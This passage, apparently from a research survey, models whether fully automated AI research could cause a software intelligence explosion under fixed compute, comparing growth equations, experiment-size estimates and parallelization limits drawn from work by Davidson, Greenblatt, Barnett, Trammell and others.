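| 0 | 100,000 | above 1 |
| 0.25 | 32,000 | above 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | above 2 |
| 0.75 | 3,200 | above 4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | none is enough; β must be negative |

In this model, suddenly adding many automated researchers may speed up progress only slightly at first, because the number of experiments hardly changes. Progress can still accelerate afterwards if δ is low, because each improvement allows more experiments.

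### When software multiplies both inputs

Davidson has also proposed an equation in which neither labour nor experiments have to be the only limit. It keeps the CES form but lets software efficiency multiply both inputs:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·F(A·K, A·(inference compute)/c)^λ

Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output. A therefore comes out of the bracket as a common factor, and what remains inside is constant when hardware is fixed:

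growth rate of A = k·A^(λ−β)

The condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1, regardless of α and the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu had concluded that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, because only labour grew with A in their equation and experiments fell further behind. In Davidson's version, the two inputs stay in balance. The speed ceiling still exists at any given moment, but it rises in proportion to A.

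Between these cases, software may help experiments less than it helps labour. If the number of experiments grows as A^(1−δ) and the number of researchers as A, the Cobb-Douglas form gives

(1−αδ)·λ > β

This reduces to the condition without a compute bottleneck at δ = 0 and to the usual Cobb-Douglas condition at δ = 1. With α = 0.67 and δ = 0.5, r must exceed 1.5. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarcer input, and the stricter condition (1−δ)·λ > β applies.

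One model with constant physical compute adds a third exponent, η, for how much each improvement in software raises the effectiveness of AI researchers. Under Cobb-Douglas, the condition then becomes

[α·(1−δ) + (1−α)·η]·λ > β

A large η can offset a high δ, for instance if better software makes researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. Nobody has been able to measure η, and human research has no close parallel, because a discovery in chemistry does not produce more chemists.

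Letting software multiply experiments also changes what history implies about r, because past research effort then grew faster than the number of chips suggests. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, this means adding the growth of software efficiency, 1.1, to the growth of compute, 1.3. With α at 0.67 and δ at 0,

growth of research effort = 0.67 × (1.3 + 1.1) + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.89

r = 1.1 / 1.89 ≈ 0.58

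An explosion requires this number to exceed 1. With software-augmented experiments, it is nearly double the 0.32 that the ordinary Cobb-Douglas calculation gave for the corresponding quantity, but still well below 1. Removing σ from the condition weakens one argument against an explosion but doesn't show that one will happen.

The same efficiency improvement may not help experiments and cognitive labour equally. Most experiments have involved training models, whereas the supply of automated researchers depends on how much compute each takes to run. An improvement that halves the compute needed to run a model may do nothing for an experiment that trains one. The equation then needs two levels of efficiency, one for experiments and one for cognitive labour, each with its own β. If σ is below 1 and the two kinds of research share the same λ, an explosion requires λ to exceed both values of β,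 because the slower-growing input limits how much the other can contribute. The only exception is a negative β for labour efficiency, which would allow an explosion even with human researchers alone.

This condition is stricter than Davidson's, but much less strict than requiring a negative β. The two kinds of efficiency may also be converging, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data production consist largely of running models. More efficient inference therefore now reduces the compute that many experiments need.

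### Experiments that keep pace with the frontier

In their second equation, Whitfill and Wu assume that experiments must grow with the largest models. With T for the compute of a laboratory's largest training run, the number of near-frontier experiments is

E = x·K/T

K/T is the number of full-sized training runs that a laboratory could do with its experiment compute. The factor x, which is at least 1, is the gain from learning from smaller runs. If researchers can predict the outcome of a full-sized run from one that uses a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000 and the minimum size of an experiment is T/1,000.

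Better software doesn't appear in this formula because it multiplies K and T equally. If a laboratory's algorithms become twice as good, its effective compute for experiments doubles, but so does the effective size of its largest model. Chan and colleagues give the same reason why algorithmic efficiency alone would not remove the bottleneck. With hardware fixed, E stays constant, which is the case δ = 1.

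The size of K/T depends heavily on definitions. Whitfill and Wu use a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. K/T is then 1/3, so with x at 1,000, OpenAI could run about 330 near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that counts all research and development compute outside final training runs, 90% of the total, as experiments. K/T is then 9, and the same x allows 9,000 experiments.

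Neither K/T nor x affects whether progress keeps accelerating, as long as both stay constant. Whitfill and Wu point this out for x, and note that x would stay constant if AI systems were no better than people at extrapolating. But automated researchers might become much better at it. If x grows as A^(1−δ), the near-frontier formula becomes the general one again. With r at 2, progress accelerates only if x grows faster than the square root of A. To keep progress accelerating after software improves a thousandfold, a laboratory that once learned from experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's size would have to learn from experiments at less than a 32,000th.

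Chan and colleagues argue that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at much larger scales. On the other side, they argue that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could improve the methods for doing this.

A laboratory could also stop training more capable models for a while and instead train models of the same capability with less and less compute, so that each improvement in efficiency allowed more experiments. Davidson suggests that a laboratory could first build up a huge AI workforce that takes little compute to run, and only then use its efficient algorithms to train far more capable models. In the formula, T would shrink as A grew, and the laboratory would choose to keep δ at 0. This works for as long as the laboratory can find efficiency gains at a fixed capability. The first attempt to train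 a much larger model would then show whether those gains also apply at that scale.

### How large the experiments behind major advances were

The case for a high minimum draws on the finding that the most valuable methods gain the most from scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Henry Josephson and his colleagues sort innovations in language models by whether their benefits depend on large amounts of compute. Among those they classify as dependent, they estimate that the Transformer cut training compute 20- to 50-fold, mixture-of-experts 7- to 11-fold, and sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, about 5- to 7-fold. RoPE and layer normalisation, which they classify as independent, each cut training compute by a factor of about 1.7.

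In a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He therefore thinks a software explosion is harder than it seems. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to innovations that depend on compute.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention were all first developed at a tiny scale. The final runs in the original papers used around 10^19 operations, which is roughly what one H100 chip can do in an hour and about seven orders of magnitude less than the frontier training runs of 2025. He suspects that the researchers first noticed the benefits in runs 5 to 100 times smaller. The larger runs helped confirm the results, but careful analysis of smaller runs might have been enough.

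Greenblatt's reply separates whether an idea becomes more valuable with scale from whether it is hard to discover in a small model, two questions that Josephson's conclusion combines. An idea can become more valuable with scale and still be easy to discover in a small model, as long as its advantage grows predictably. The paper itself acknowledges that researchers may often first identify such innovations in smaller experiments.

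The paper's own experiments show both the danger of small tests and a way around it. They compare each method with a baseline model at two sizes, using the compute-equivalent gain. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | At about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
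| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |

A researcher who looked only at the smaller models would reject the first two methods and overestimate the last two. Comparing both sizes shows that sparse attention and multi-query attention are catching up with the baseline. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a longer series of small models might be enough.

Training loss is also the wrong test for multi-query attention, as Greenblatt points out. The method is meant to make finished models more efficient to run, and in the original 2019 experiments it cut the time needed to produce each word from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Anyone who calculated a larger model's memory needs could have predicted that the method would become more important.

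Greenblatt acknowledges that his examples are unusually large single advances, which are easier to notice in small experiments than a 10% improvement. The versions of these advances that companies use today probably also rely on larger tests, and unpublished recent methods may be harder to extrapolate. His reply therefore shows that small experiments have been enough to discover some major ideas, but not how many they would miss.

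Published successes also leave out the ideas that looked good in small models and failed in large ones. Telling these apart from the ideas that work in large models may take a larger experiment than finding the idea did. In the earlier example, the laboratory could spend a tenth of its 10^26 operations on tests of 10^20 operations each. This would screen 100,000 ideas and leave enough compute for 900 full-sized experiments on the most promising ones. Screening would help even if the small tests were often wrong, as long as it raised the success rate of the full-sized experiments enough to make up for running 10% fewer of them. A high minimum for confirming ideas is therefore much less restrictive if the minimum for screening them is low.

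### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025) made a more systematic count in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which covers 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he added up the compute used to train all the models for it, including those that tested variants.

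The Transformer required a total of 4×10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. The optimiser AdamW required about 2×10^19. FlashAttention, which speeds up a Transformer by moving data around the chip more efficiently, required about 6×10^20. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute because they perform the same mathematics faster, so a short test can show the gain. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model over many chips, used a negligible number of operations but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

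Barnett then asks how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This suggests that m in the threshold model has often been very small, since a single experiment used at most the total compute for its paper, and usually less.

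These totals understate the compute used for the research because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovations built on, and later papers that confirmed the innovations at a larger scale. The sample also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as all post-training. However, researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to use it sparingly, so they may have used more than they needed.

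Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). This is Barnett's most troubling result for the prospect of a software explosion. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations in 2028. That is 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025 used, but tens of thousands of times more than the Transformer needed.

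The trend allows a rough estimate of δ. Suppose the smallest informative experiment grows as a power δ of the frontier model's effective compute, A·T. Its physical cost is then proportional to (A·T)^δ/A. If software efficiency grew threefold a year and training compute 4.1-fold, a 2.5-fold rise in the cost of experiments gives

δ = (ln 2.5 + ln 3) / (ln 3 + ln 4.1) ≈ 0.8

Barnett's interval corresponds to a δ between about 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.8, a hundredfold improvement in software would allow only about 2.5 times as many experiments, and acceleration would require r to exceed 5. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers used only as much compute as they needed. When chips are plentiful, researchers run larger experiments even when smaller ones would be enough. But the estimate shows that m can be small today even if δ is high, so a laboratory might be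 able to run thousands of informative experiments now and still gain few more as its software improves.

### How far careful tuning can shrink an experiment

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Earlier surveys had found them unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, find that they hold in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in less than an hour on one chip. This suggests that the earlier unreliability may have come from careless experiments rather than from the models' size.

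The condition is a thorough search for good settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 settings at each size, they could not see a law. The results were still too noisy with 16 settings, and the law they found with 64 extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only when they tried 256. The search has to be this thorough for small models because fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

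The relevant minimum is therefore the compute for the whole search, not for one run, but the saving is still large. If training data grow in proportion to model size, a run with 268 million parameters uses about 4,500 times as much compute as one with 4 million. All 256 runs at the smallest size use about a seventeenth of the compute of one run at the largest.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that had taken the field years to settle, whether a Transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each layer. Their small experiments correctly indicated that rescaling before the layer works better as models grow. Automated researchers could do a lot of this patient work, which is one way more labour could lower m.

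But Lourie and colleagues find that small errors compound when they extrapolate the loss itself, so small models are better for predicting which of two designs will perform better than by how much. Their largest test model was also tiny by current standards, and their method applies to changes in the model, while research on training data probably requires different techniques. Predicting loss also may not be enough to choose between designs, because the errors in two forecasts can be larger than the difference between them. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth of its compute, but it had already chosen the design.

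### A decade of scarcer near-frontier experiments

Davidson argues from history that experiments don't have to grow along with the largest training runs. Over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments at, say, 1% of their size. Software progress should have slowed if such experiments were the bottleneck, but it didn't.

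Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates of four- to fivefold a year for training compute since 2010 and, recently, about 3.3-fold a year for the stock of chips. If these rates had held for ten years, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64.

The argument is even stronger when written as an equation. If near-frontier experiments were the only limit on research, the growth rate of A would be

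k·A^(−β)·E^λ

For growth to stay constant while E fell, A^(−β) would have had to rise, which requires a negative β. A negative β makes an explosion possible when δ is 1. A sceptic who accepts both a strict near-frontier bottleneck and a decade of steady progress therefore can't conclude that an explosion is impossible.

Josephson answers in Epoch AI's newsletter that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with a frontier training run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal which methods benefit from scale, so laboratories didn't need a constant supply of near-frontier ones. This explains why progress continued, but accepting it means conceding much of Davidson's point. If experiments at a shrinking fraction of the frontier's size were enough, then δ is below 1. On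 Josephson's account, progress may still have depended on experiments growing in absolute terms, which could not easily continue on a fixed stock of chips.

More researchers may also have compensated for the lack of experiments. Davidson has since suggested that the number of near-frontier experiments within a leading laboratory may have fallen only slightly or stayed level. He guesses that cognitive labour grew about a hundredfold over the decade, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If ρ is −0.4, labour and experiments start with equal weights, and the number of experiments stays constant, a tenfold rise in effective labour multiplies research effort by 2.4, so experiments would have become more of a bottleneck without stopping progress.

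This version fits the history only if ideas have barely become harder to find. If A tripled every year, it rose about 59,000-fold in the decade. With λ at 1, a 2.4-fold rise in effort could sustain that growth only if β were about 0.08. With fixed hardware, unlimited labour would then make progress at most 2.3 times as fast as it is now, so progress would not explode. The pace would decline very slowly afterwards, falling by about 43% over the next thousandfold improvement in software.

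It is also possible that the discovery of new ideas did slow down, but the slowdown didn't show up in the usual measurements. Part of measured software progress came from using existing methods in larger training runs. If that part made up for a falling rate of discovery, total progress could have looked steady while near-frontier experiments became a tighter limit on discovery. Testing this would require estimates of how much each year's new ideas improved models of the same size, but the published estimates at fixed scale are too few and too far apart in time.

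## What each equation predicts when automated researchers become abundant

Suppose a laboratory automates its research overnight, raising cognitive labour 1,000-fold while experiment compute stays the same. Suppose also that λ is 1, meaning the new researchers don't repeat each other's work. Software progress then becomes either 1,000 times faster or no faster, depending on where compute enters the equation.

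### The immediate jump

The table is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. The last column repeats the calculation with λ at 0.5.

| Where compute enters | Calculation for λ = 1 | Jump, λ = 1 | Jump, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Discovery multiplier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Payoff multiplier, half of past progress from scaling | 0.5 × 1,000 | 500 | 16 |
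| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.4 | 1,000^0.6 | 63 | 7.9 |
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.67 | 1,000^0.33 | 10 | 3.1 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2, equal weights | (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^−0.2)^−5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4, equal weights | (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^−0.4)^−2.5 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Binding threshold, same choice of experiments | experiments already fill the chips | 1 | 1 |

The figure for the payoff multiplier compares the new pace with today's, when training runs are still growing.

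The threshold row assumes that experiments already use all the chips' capacity. If today's staff can run only half the experiments that the chips allow, automation doubles the pace. Choosing experiments better could increase it further.

Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.67 and CES with ρ = −0.2 both give 10, but only because the CES rows use equal weights. If CES also uses α = 0.67, it gives 4.1 at ρ = −0.2 and 2.5 at ρ = −0.4.

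The CES weights describe a laboratory on the day automation arrives, so they can't be the same for every laboratory. In a comment on Forethought's research note, Greenblatt imagines a company with today's chips and one slow researcher called Bob. Bob could assume equal weights and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only a few times, although real laboratories are already far faster than he is. At ρ = −0.4, the same thousandfold increase in labour produces a 4.9-fold jump if labour and compute start out equally important, but a 16-fold jump if the laboratory starts with a tenth of that labour.

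Davidson and Houlden consider a similar case, a 900-fold rise in cognitive labour, and cite a survey about it. Five AI researchers guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of overall progress, that mean implies that software progress would become about 10 times faster. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28.

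Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 for the jump, with a median of 8. They chose a cautious range partly because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy gains before full automation. In a Cobb-Douglas form with λ at 1, a jump of 8 from 900 times the labour corresponds to an α of about 0.69, and a jump of 32 to an α of about 0.49.

### Recalculating r

Whether progress keeps accelerating after the jump depends on r. A forecaster who moves compute elsewhere in the equation has to re-estimate r, because the move changes how much past progress to credit to researchers.

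The calculation is the same for every placement. The past growth of software that came from research, divided by the past growth of research effort, gives r. This is multiplied by the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by 1% and hardware stays fixed. An explosion requires the product to exceed 1.

The predictions use Ho and Whitfill's logarithmic growth rates (natural log) for OpenAI, which are 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, with α = 0.67.

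**With researchers as the only input**, effort grew as fast as staff, so r = 1.1/0.85 = 1.29. A 1% rise in A lets the same chips run 1% more automated researchers, so the value to compare with 1 is also 1.29.

**Payoff multiplier.** The LSTM and Transformer experiments imply that, for software that improves threefold a year, half of the growth comes from larger training runs. If so, research produced growth of only 0.55 a year. Then r = 0.55/0.85 = 0.65, and the value to compare with 1 is also 0.65.

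**Cobb-Douglas.** Counting compute as part of past effort gives the r of about 0.95 calculated earlier. With K fixed, a 1% rise in A raises effort by only 0.33%, which reduces r to 0.32.

**Software-augmented experiments.** r falls to 0.58 when the estimate includes the extra experiments that better software allowed. A 1% rise in A raises both inputs by 1%, so the value stays at 0.58.

**Near-frontier experiments in a Cobb-Douglas form.** If the largest training runs grew as fast as total compute, the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. Effort then grew only through staff, at 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28, so r = 1.1/0.28 = 3.9. A 1% rise in A raises effort by 0.33%, and multiplying 0.33 by r gives 1.29.

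The last column below shows how much the growth rate of A changes each time A doubles, again with λ at 1.

| Where compute enters | r | Effect of 1% more A on effort | Value to compare with 1 | Change in growth rate per doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.29 | 1% | 1.29 | +17% |
| Payoff multiplier | 0.65 | 1% | 0.65 | −31% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.95 | 0.33% | 0.32 | −39% |
| Software-augmented experiments | 0.58 | 1% | 0.58 | −39% |
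| Near-frontier experiments, Cobb-Douglas | 3.9 | 0.33% | 1.29 | +5% |

The near-frontier result, (1−α) × 1.1 / ((1−α) × 0.85), matches the researchers-only result because the factors of 1−α cancel. In the ordinary Cobb-Douglas calculation, growing compute helped research in the past but stops helping once hardware is fixed. The number of near-frontier experiments did not increase over the period, so past progress occurred under the same shortage of experiments that the automated laboratory will face, and fixing the hardware removes no source of growth.

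This makes a strict need for near-frontier experiments look surprisingly favourable to an explosion, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the number of these experiments stayed constant. The value falls to 1 if the number rose by 13% a year, and rises to about 1.7 if it fell by 10% a year. Acceleration is also much weaker than in the researchers-only case, at 5% per doubling instead of 17%, even though the two values are equal.

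This result also depends on the Cobb-Douglas form. If near-frontier experiments were the only limit on research, a constant number of them would have produced steady growth only if β were zero. Progress would then continue at today's pace after automation, with neither a jump nor acceleration.

The values of 0.32 and 0.58 give the same forecast. Letting software multiply experiments changes K^α·L^(1−α) into (A·K)^α·L^(1−α), which adds a factor of A^α that combines with the A^(1−β) already in Jones's equation. A forecaster who fits both versions to the same history gets a β of 1.05 for the first and 1.72 for the second, and the difference of 0.67 exactly offsets the added A^α. Davidson's proposal therefore makes no difference to a forecast in Cobb-Douglas form, though it does matter when σ is below 1.

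For the discovery multiplier, compute's contribution depends on β itself, so the shortcut doesn't work. With λ at 1 and s at 0.4, steady growth requires

1.1·β = 0.4 × (1−β) × 1.3 + 0.85

which gives β = 0.85 and r = 1.18. So even the placement that leaves the jump at 1,000 lowers r a little.

A laboratory can also face several of these constraints at once. If research effort has a Cobb-Douglas form and half of measured progress came from scaling, the jump is 4.9 and the value to compare with 1 is 0.16.

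### From the jump to a hundredfold improvement

Together, the two results give the time the laboratory would need to improve its software tenfold, and then tenfold again. On today's trend, with staff and chips both growing, each tenfold gain takes 2.1 years. In the next table, λ stays at 1, hardware stays fixed, and each row uses the β that fits the growth rates above.

| Where compute enters | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain |
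|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| Payoff multiplier | 3 days | 11 days |
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.4 | 18 days | 40 days |
| Near-frontier experiments, Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.67 | 2.4 months | 2 months |
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.67 | 6.6 months | 2.8 years |
| CES, ρ = −0.2, equal weights | 7 months | 4 years |
| CES, ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 1.5 years | 14 years |
| Near-frontier experiments as the only limit | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |

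Both rows with α = 0.67 start with the same tenfold jump, but they differ by a factor of 17 by the second tenfold gain. In the ordinary Cobb-Douglas case, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would take about 3.4 years to achieve the whole hundredfold improvement, only slightly less than the 4.2 years an ordinary laboratory would take if it kept hiring people and buying chips on today's trend.

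The payoff multiplier and Cobb-Douglas with α at 0.4 both predict several years of software progress within about two months, but no explosion. For someone worried about how quickly the world must adapt, this initial burst may matter more than whether growth keeps accelerating afterwards.

Davidson and Houlden simulate this path with more favourable returns. Their central estimate of the value compared with 1 is 1.2, and they let it fall to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They find about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

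### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

So far, the automated researchers have run on chips that nobody wanted for experiments. A real laboratory has to choose. Let u be the share of its research chips that runs researchers, which leaves 1−u for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas form, research effort is proportional to

(1−u)^α·u^(1−α)

The laboratory should move chips towards researchers until the last chip adds the same amount of effort in either use:

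(1−α)/u = α/(1−u), so u = 1−α

With α at 0.67, a third of the chips should run researchers and two thirds experiments. With α at 0.4, researchers should get 60% of the chips. The best share doesn't depend on A. When each researcher needs half as much compute, the laboratory runs twice as many researchers on the same chips and keeps the compute for experiments unchanged.

Moderate mistakes in dividing chips between researchers and experiments reduce effort only slightly. With α at 0.67, effort is 6% below its maximum if a laboratory splits its chips evenly, and 18% below if it gives researchers only 10% of them. If it gives researchers 90%, effort is 61% below the maximum.

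Sharing chips between experiments and automated researchers also reduces the immediate jump in effort. Suppose a laboratory uses all its research chips for experiments on the day before automation, then switches a third of them to running 1,000 times as much cognitive labour. Reducing K by a third multiplies effort by 0.67^0.67, or 0.76, so effort rises by a factor of about 7.5 instead of 10.

If ρ is negative, the best share of hardware to give researchers shrinks as they need less compute to run. Starting from an even split with equal weights, a thousandfold rise in A lowers the researchers' share to 24% at ρ = −0.2 and 12% at ρ = −0.4. The freed chips go to experiments, so K rises even though total hardware is fixed, but it can at most double, which is too little to remove the ceiling.

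With a threshold, the laboratory should run just enough researchers to staff its experiments and use every other chip for experiments. If researchers take 20% of the chips at first and each then needs only a tenth as many, their share falls to 2.4%. The number of experiments rises by 22%, and further reductions in chips per researcher could not raise the total gain above 25%. The exception is when extra thought improves the choice or design of experiments. If another thousand hours of planning makes each experiment twice as informative, the laboratory should run many more researchers than the minimum needed to staff its experiments.

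Tadepalli leaves the division of chips between inference, training and experiments to future research.

Automation also makes a laboratory more sensitive to its total supply of compute. Greenblatt estimates that cutting compute to a fifth would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 at a laboratory with human researchers, but by 3.5 at a fully automated one. The laboratory with human researchers loses only experiments, so its slowdown is 5^0.5, or 2.2, with α at 0.5, and 2.0 with the exponent of 0.43 from the *AI 2027* survey.

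When an automated laboratory has less compute, it loses researchers as well as experiments. Greenblatt assumes that the remaining researchers are as fast and able as before, and that losing parallel researchers slows progress less than losing speed would, because some of their work was duplicated. With an exponent of 0.5 for that duplication, the slowdown is 5^(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.3. He raises this to 3.5 because he expects experiment compute to matter more after automation, and because a shortage of chips might also slow each researcher.

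Without duplication, both inputs and the pace of research would fall to a fifth. Fixed hardware therefore constrains an automated laboratory more tightly than α alone implies.

### A limit on parallel work

In the first row of the last table, an automated laboratory improves its software tenfold in 14 hours. A single useful experiment can take longer than that. The equation allows this result because it puts no limit on parallel work, even when λ is below 1.

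*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, Epoch AI, 2026) proposes a limit on how much adding researchers can speed up R&D. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, then repeat the process with what they have learned.

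In Trammell's model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or "parallelization technology". This technology lets people and machines divide the work, carry it out together and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

He identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, because later steps of a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Second, researchers have to avoid redundant plans, learn from each other's results and spread themselves over promising directions.

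Trying every possible version of a ten-trillion-parameter model at once would not avoid the problem. Even if each parameter were a single bit, storing all the versions would need a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects that automation could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

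A simple way to add the limit to Jones's equation is

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·min(F, P)^λ

P is the most research effort that current technology can use at once, and it grows as A^φ. When P is the scarcer of the two, the growth rate of A varies as A^(φλ−β). Trammell distinguishes three cases, which look like this when research needs only thought and F grows in proportion to A:

- **P keeps up with research inputs (φ is at least 1).** The limit never takes hold after automation if it did not before, and progress accelerates if r exceeds 1, as usual.
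- **P grows more slowly than inputs but faster than ideas get harder to find (φ is between β/λ and 1).** Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- **P grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty (φ equals β/λ).** Automation can raise the growth rate, but growth then stays exponential.

The researchers-only estimate of r is 1.29, which makes β/λ 0.77, so an explosion requires φ to be above 0.77. Nobody has measured φ. If r is below 1, there is no explosion in any of the three cases. Trammell concludes that the usual estimates of r are still informative, but that an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that an explosion would happen.

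Compute bottlenecks make this long-run condition easier to meet. In a Cobb-Douglas form with α = 0.67, effort grows only as A^0.33, so a φ of 0.33 is enough for P to keep up. The parallelization limit therefore matters most to forecasters who give experiment compute little weight.

The immediate jump is a different matter, because on the first day the laboratory still has today's tools. P limits research effort *after* K and L have produced it, so it applies wherever compute enters the equation. Suppose 5% of a project's time today goes to steps that nobody can overlap, and extra effort shortens only the other 95%. If a formula predicts that effort rises F-fold, the project speeds up by

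1 / (0.95/F + 0.05)

With a serial share of 5%, the largest jump falls from 1,000 to about 20, the payoff multiplier's from 500 to 10, and Cobb-Douglas's from 63 to 15. The two jumps of 10 fall to 7, and the jump of 4.9 falls to 4.1. Only the threshold's jump stays the same, at 1. The 5% is invented, but even a small serial share removes most of the disagreement about the first day, because forecasts of 1,000 and 63 would both have to drop to around 15 or 20.

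This limit is related to the minimum time per round of improvement that Ord considers. Ord's minimum is the time between generations of AI systems, while Trammell's limit also applies to research within a generation. Neither prevents AI systems from becoming better researchers. Trammell points out that smarter or more varied systems could speed up research without an increase in their number. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, and his argument is mainly about when.

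### Leaving the form of the equation open

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists first released in July 2026, treats experiment compute as a separate input to algorithmic progress without specifying where it enters the equation. Earlier work gave research effort a specific formula, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the correct formula unknown because it depends on how much greater intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. They ask only how strongly progress responds to each input now.

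In their basic condition, a 1% rise in A affects the rate of discovery in two ways. Past ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which speeds up research. Progress accelerates if the two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%.

Adding a fixed supply of experiment compute does not change this condition, but it could weaken the second effect. If AI capabilities and experiments are strong complements, each further gain in capability helps less, and acceleration can turn into a slowdown, as in the CES form.

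Progress can also come in spurts because AI helps with some parts of the software more than others. Suppose the compute a model needs is the sum of two parts, and AI can improve only one of them. If the parts are equal at first, even unlimited progress on that one can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking results takes little compute, as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where checking takes a lot. Experiment compute could therefore slow progress on one part of the software and so limit overall progress.

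To quantify the condition, they combine human researchers, inference compute and experiment compute into a single measure of effort, weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. They set the growth of both effort and efficiency at threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

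With these values, progress accelerates if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, which compounds to about a fourfold increase over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and over that period Anthropic's staff went from seeing no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive.

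Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only part of research, and accounting for experiment compute lowers the estimate a lot. If people did four times as much work and α is 0.67, research effort rose by a factor of 4^0.33, or 1.6, which is only 3% per point. However, they expect the benefit of each point to be growing, so the next point may be worth more than the recent average.

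Another of their methods treats the amount of AI labour as inference compute multiplied by a power γ of capability. The gain in effort per point is then γ times inference's share of research spending. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach a 15% gain, inference would need to take about half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Once AI systems have replaced the human researchers, inference's share in a Cobb-Douglas form is 1−α, so even with γ at 0.3, acceleration requires α to be below about 0.49. Greenblatt's value of 0.4 meets this condition, but Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 is too high.

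This calculation is stricter than the ones above because it counts only the benefit of more *capable* researchers. An appendix adds the benefit of running more of them. More efficient inference increases the supply of AI labour, which then improves both inference and training. This second loop can produce acceleration even if the first is too weak to do so. The appendix leaves out experiment compute to keep the diagram simple, so it doesn't show how much a shortage of experiments would weaken the loop.

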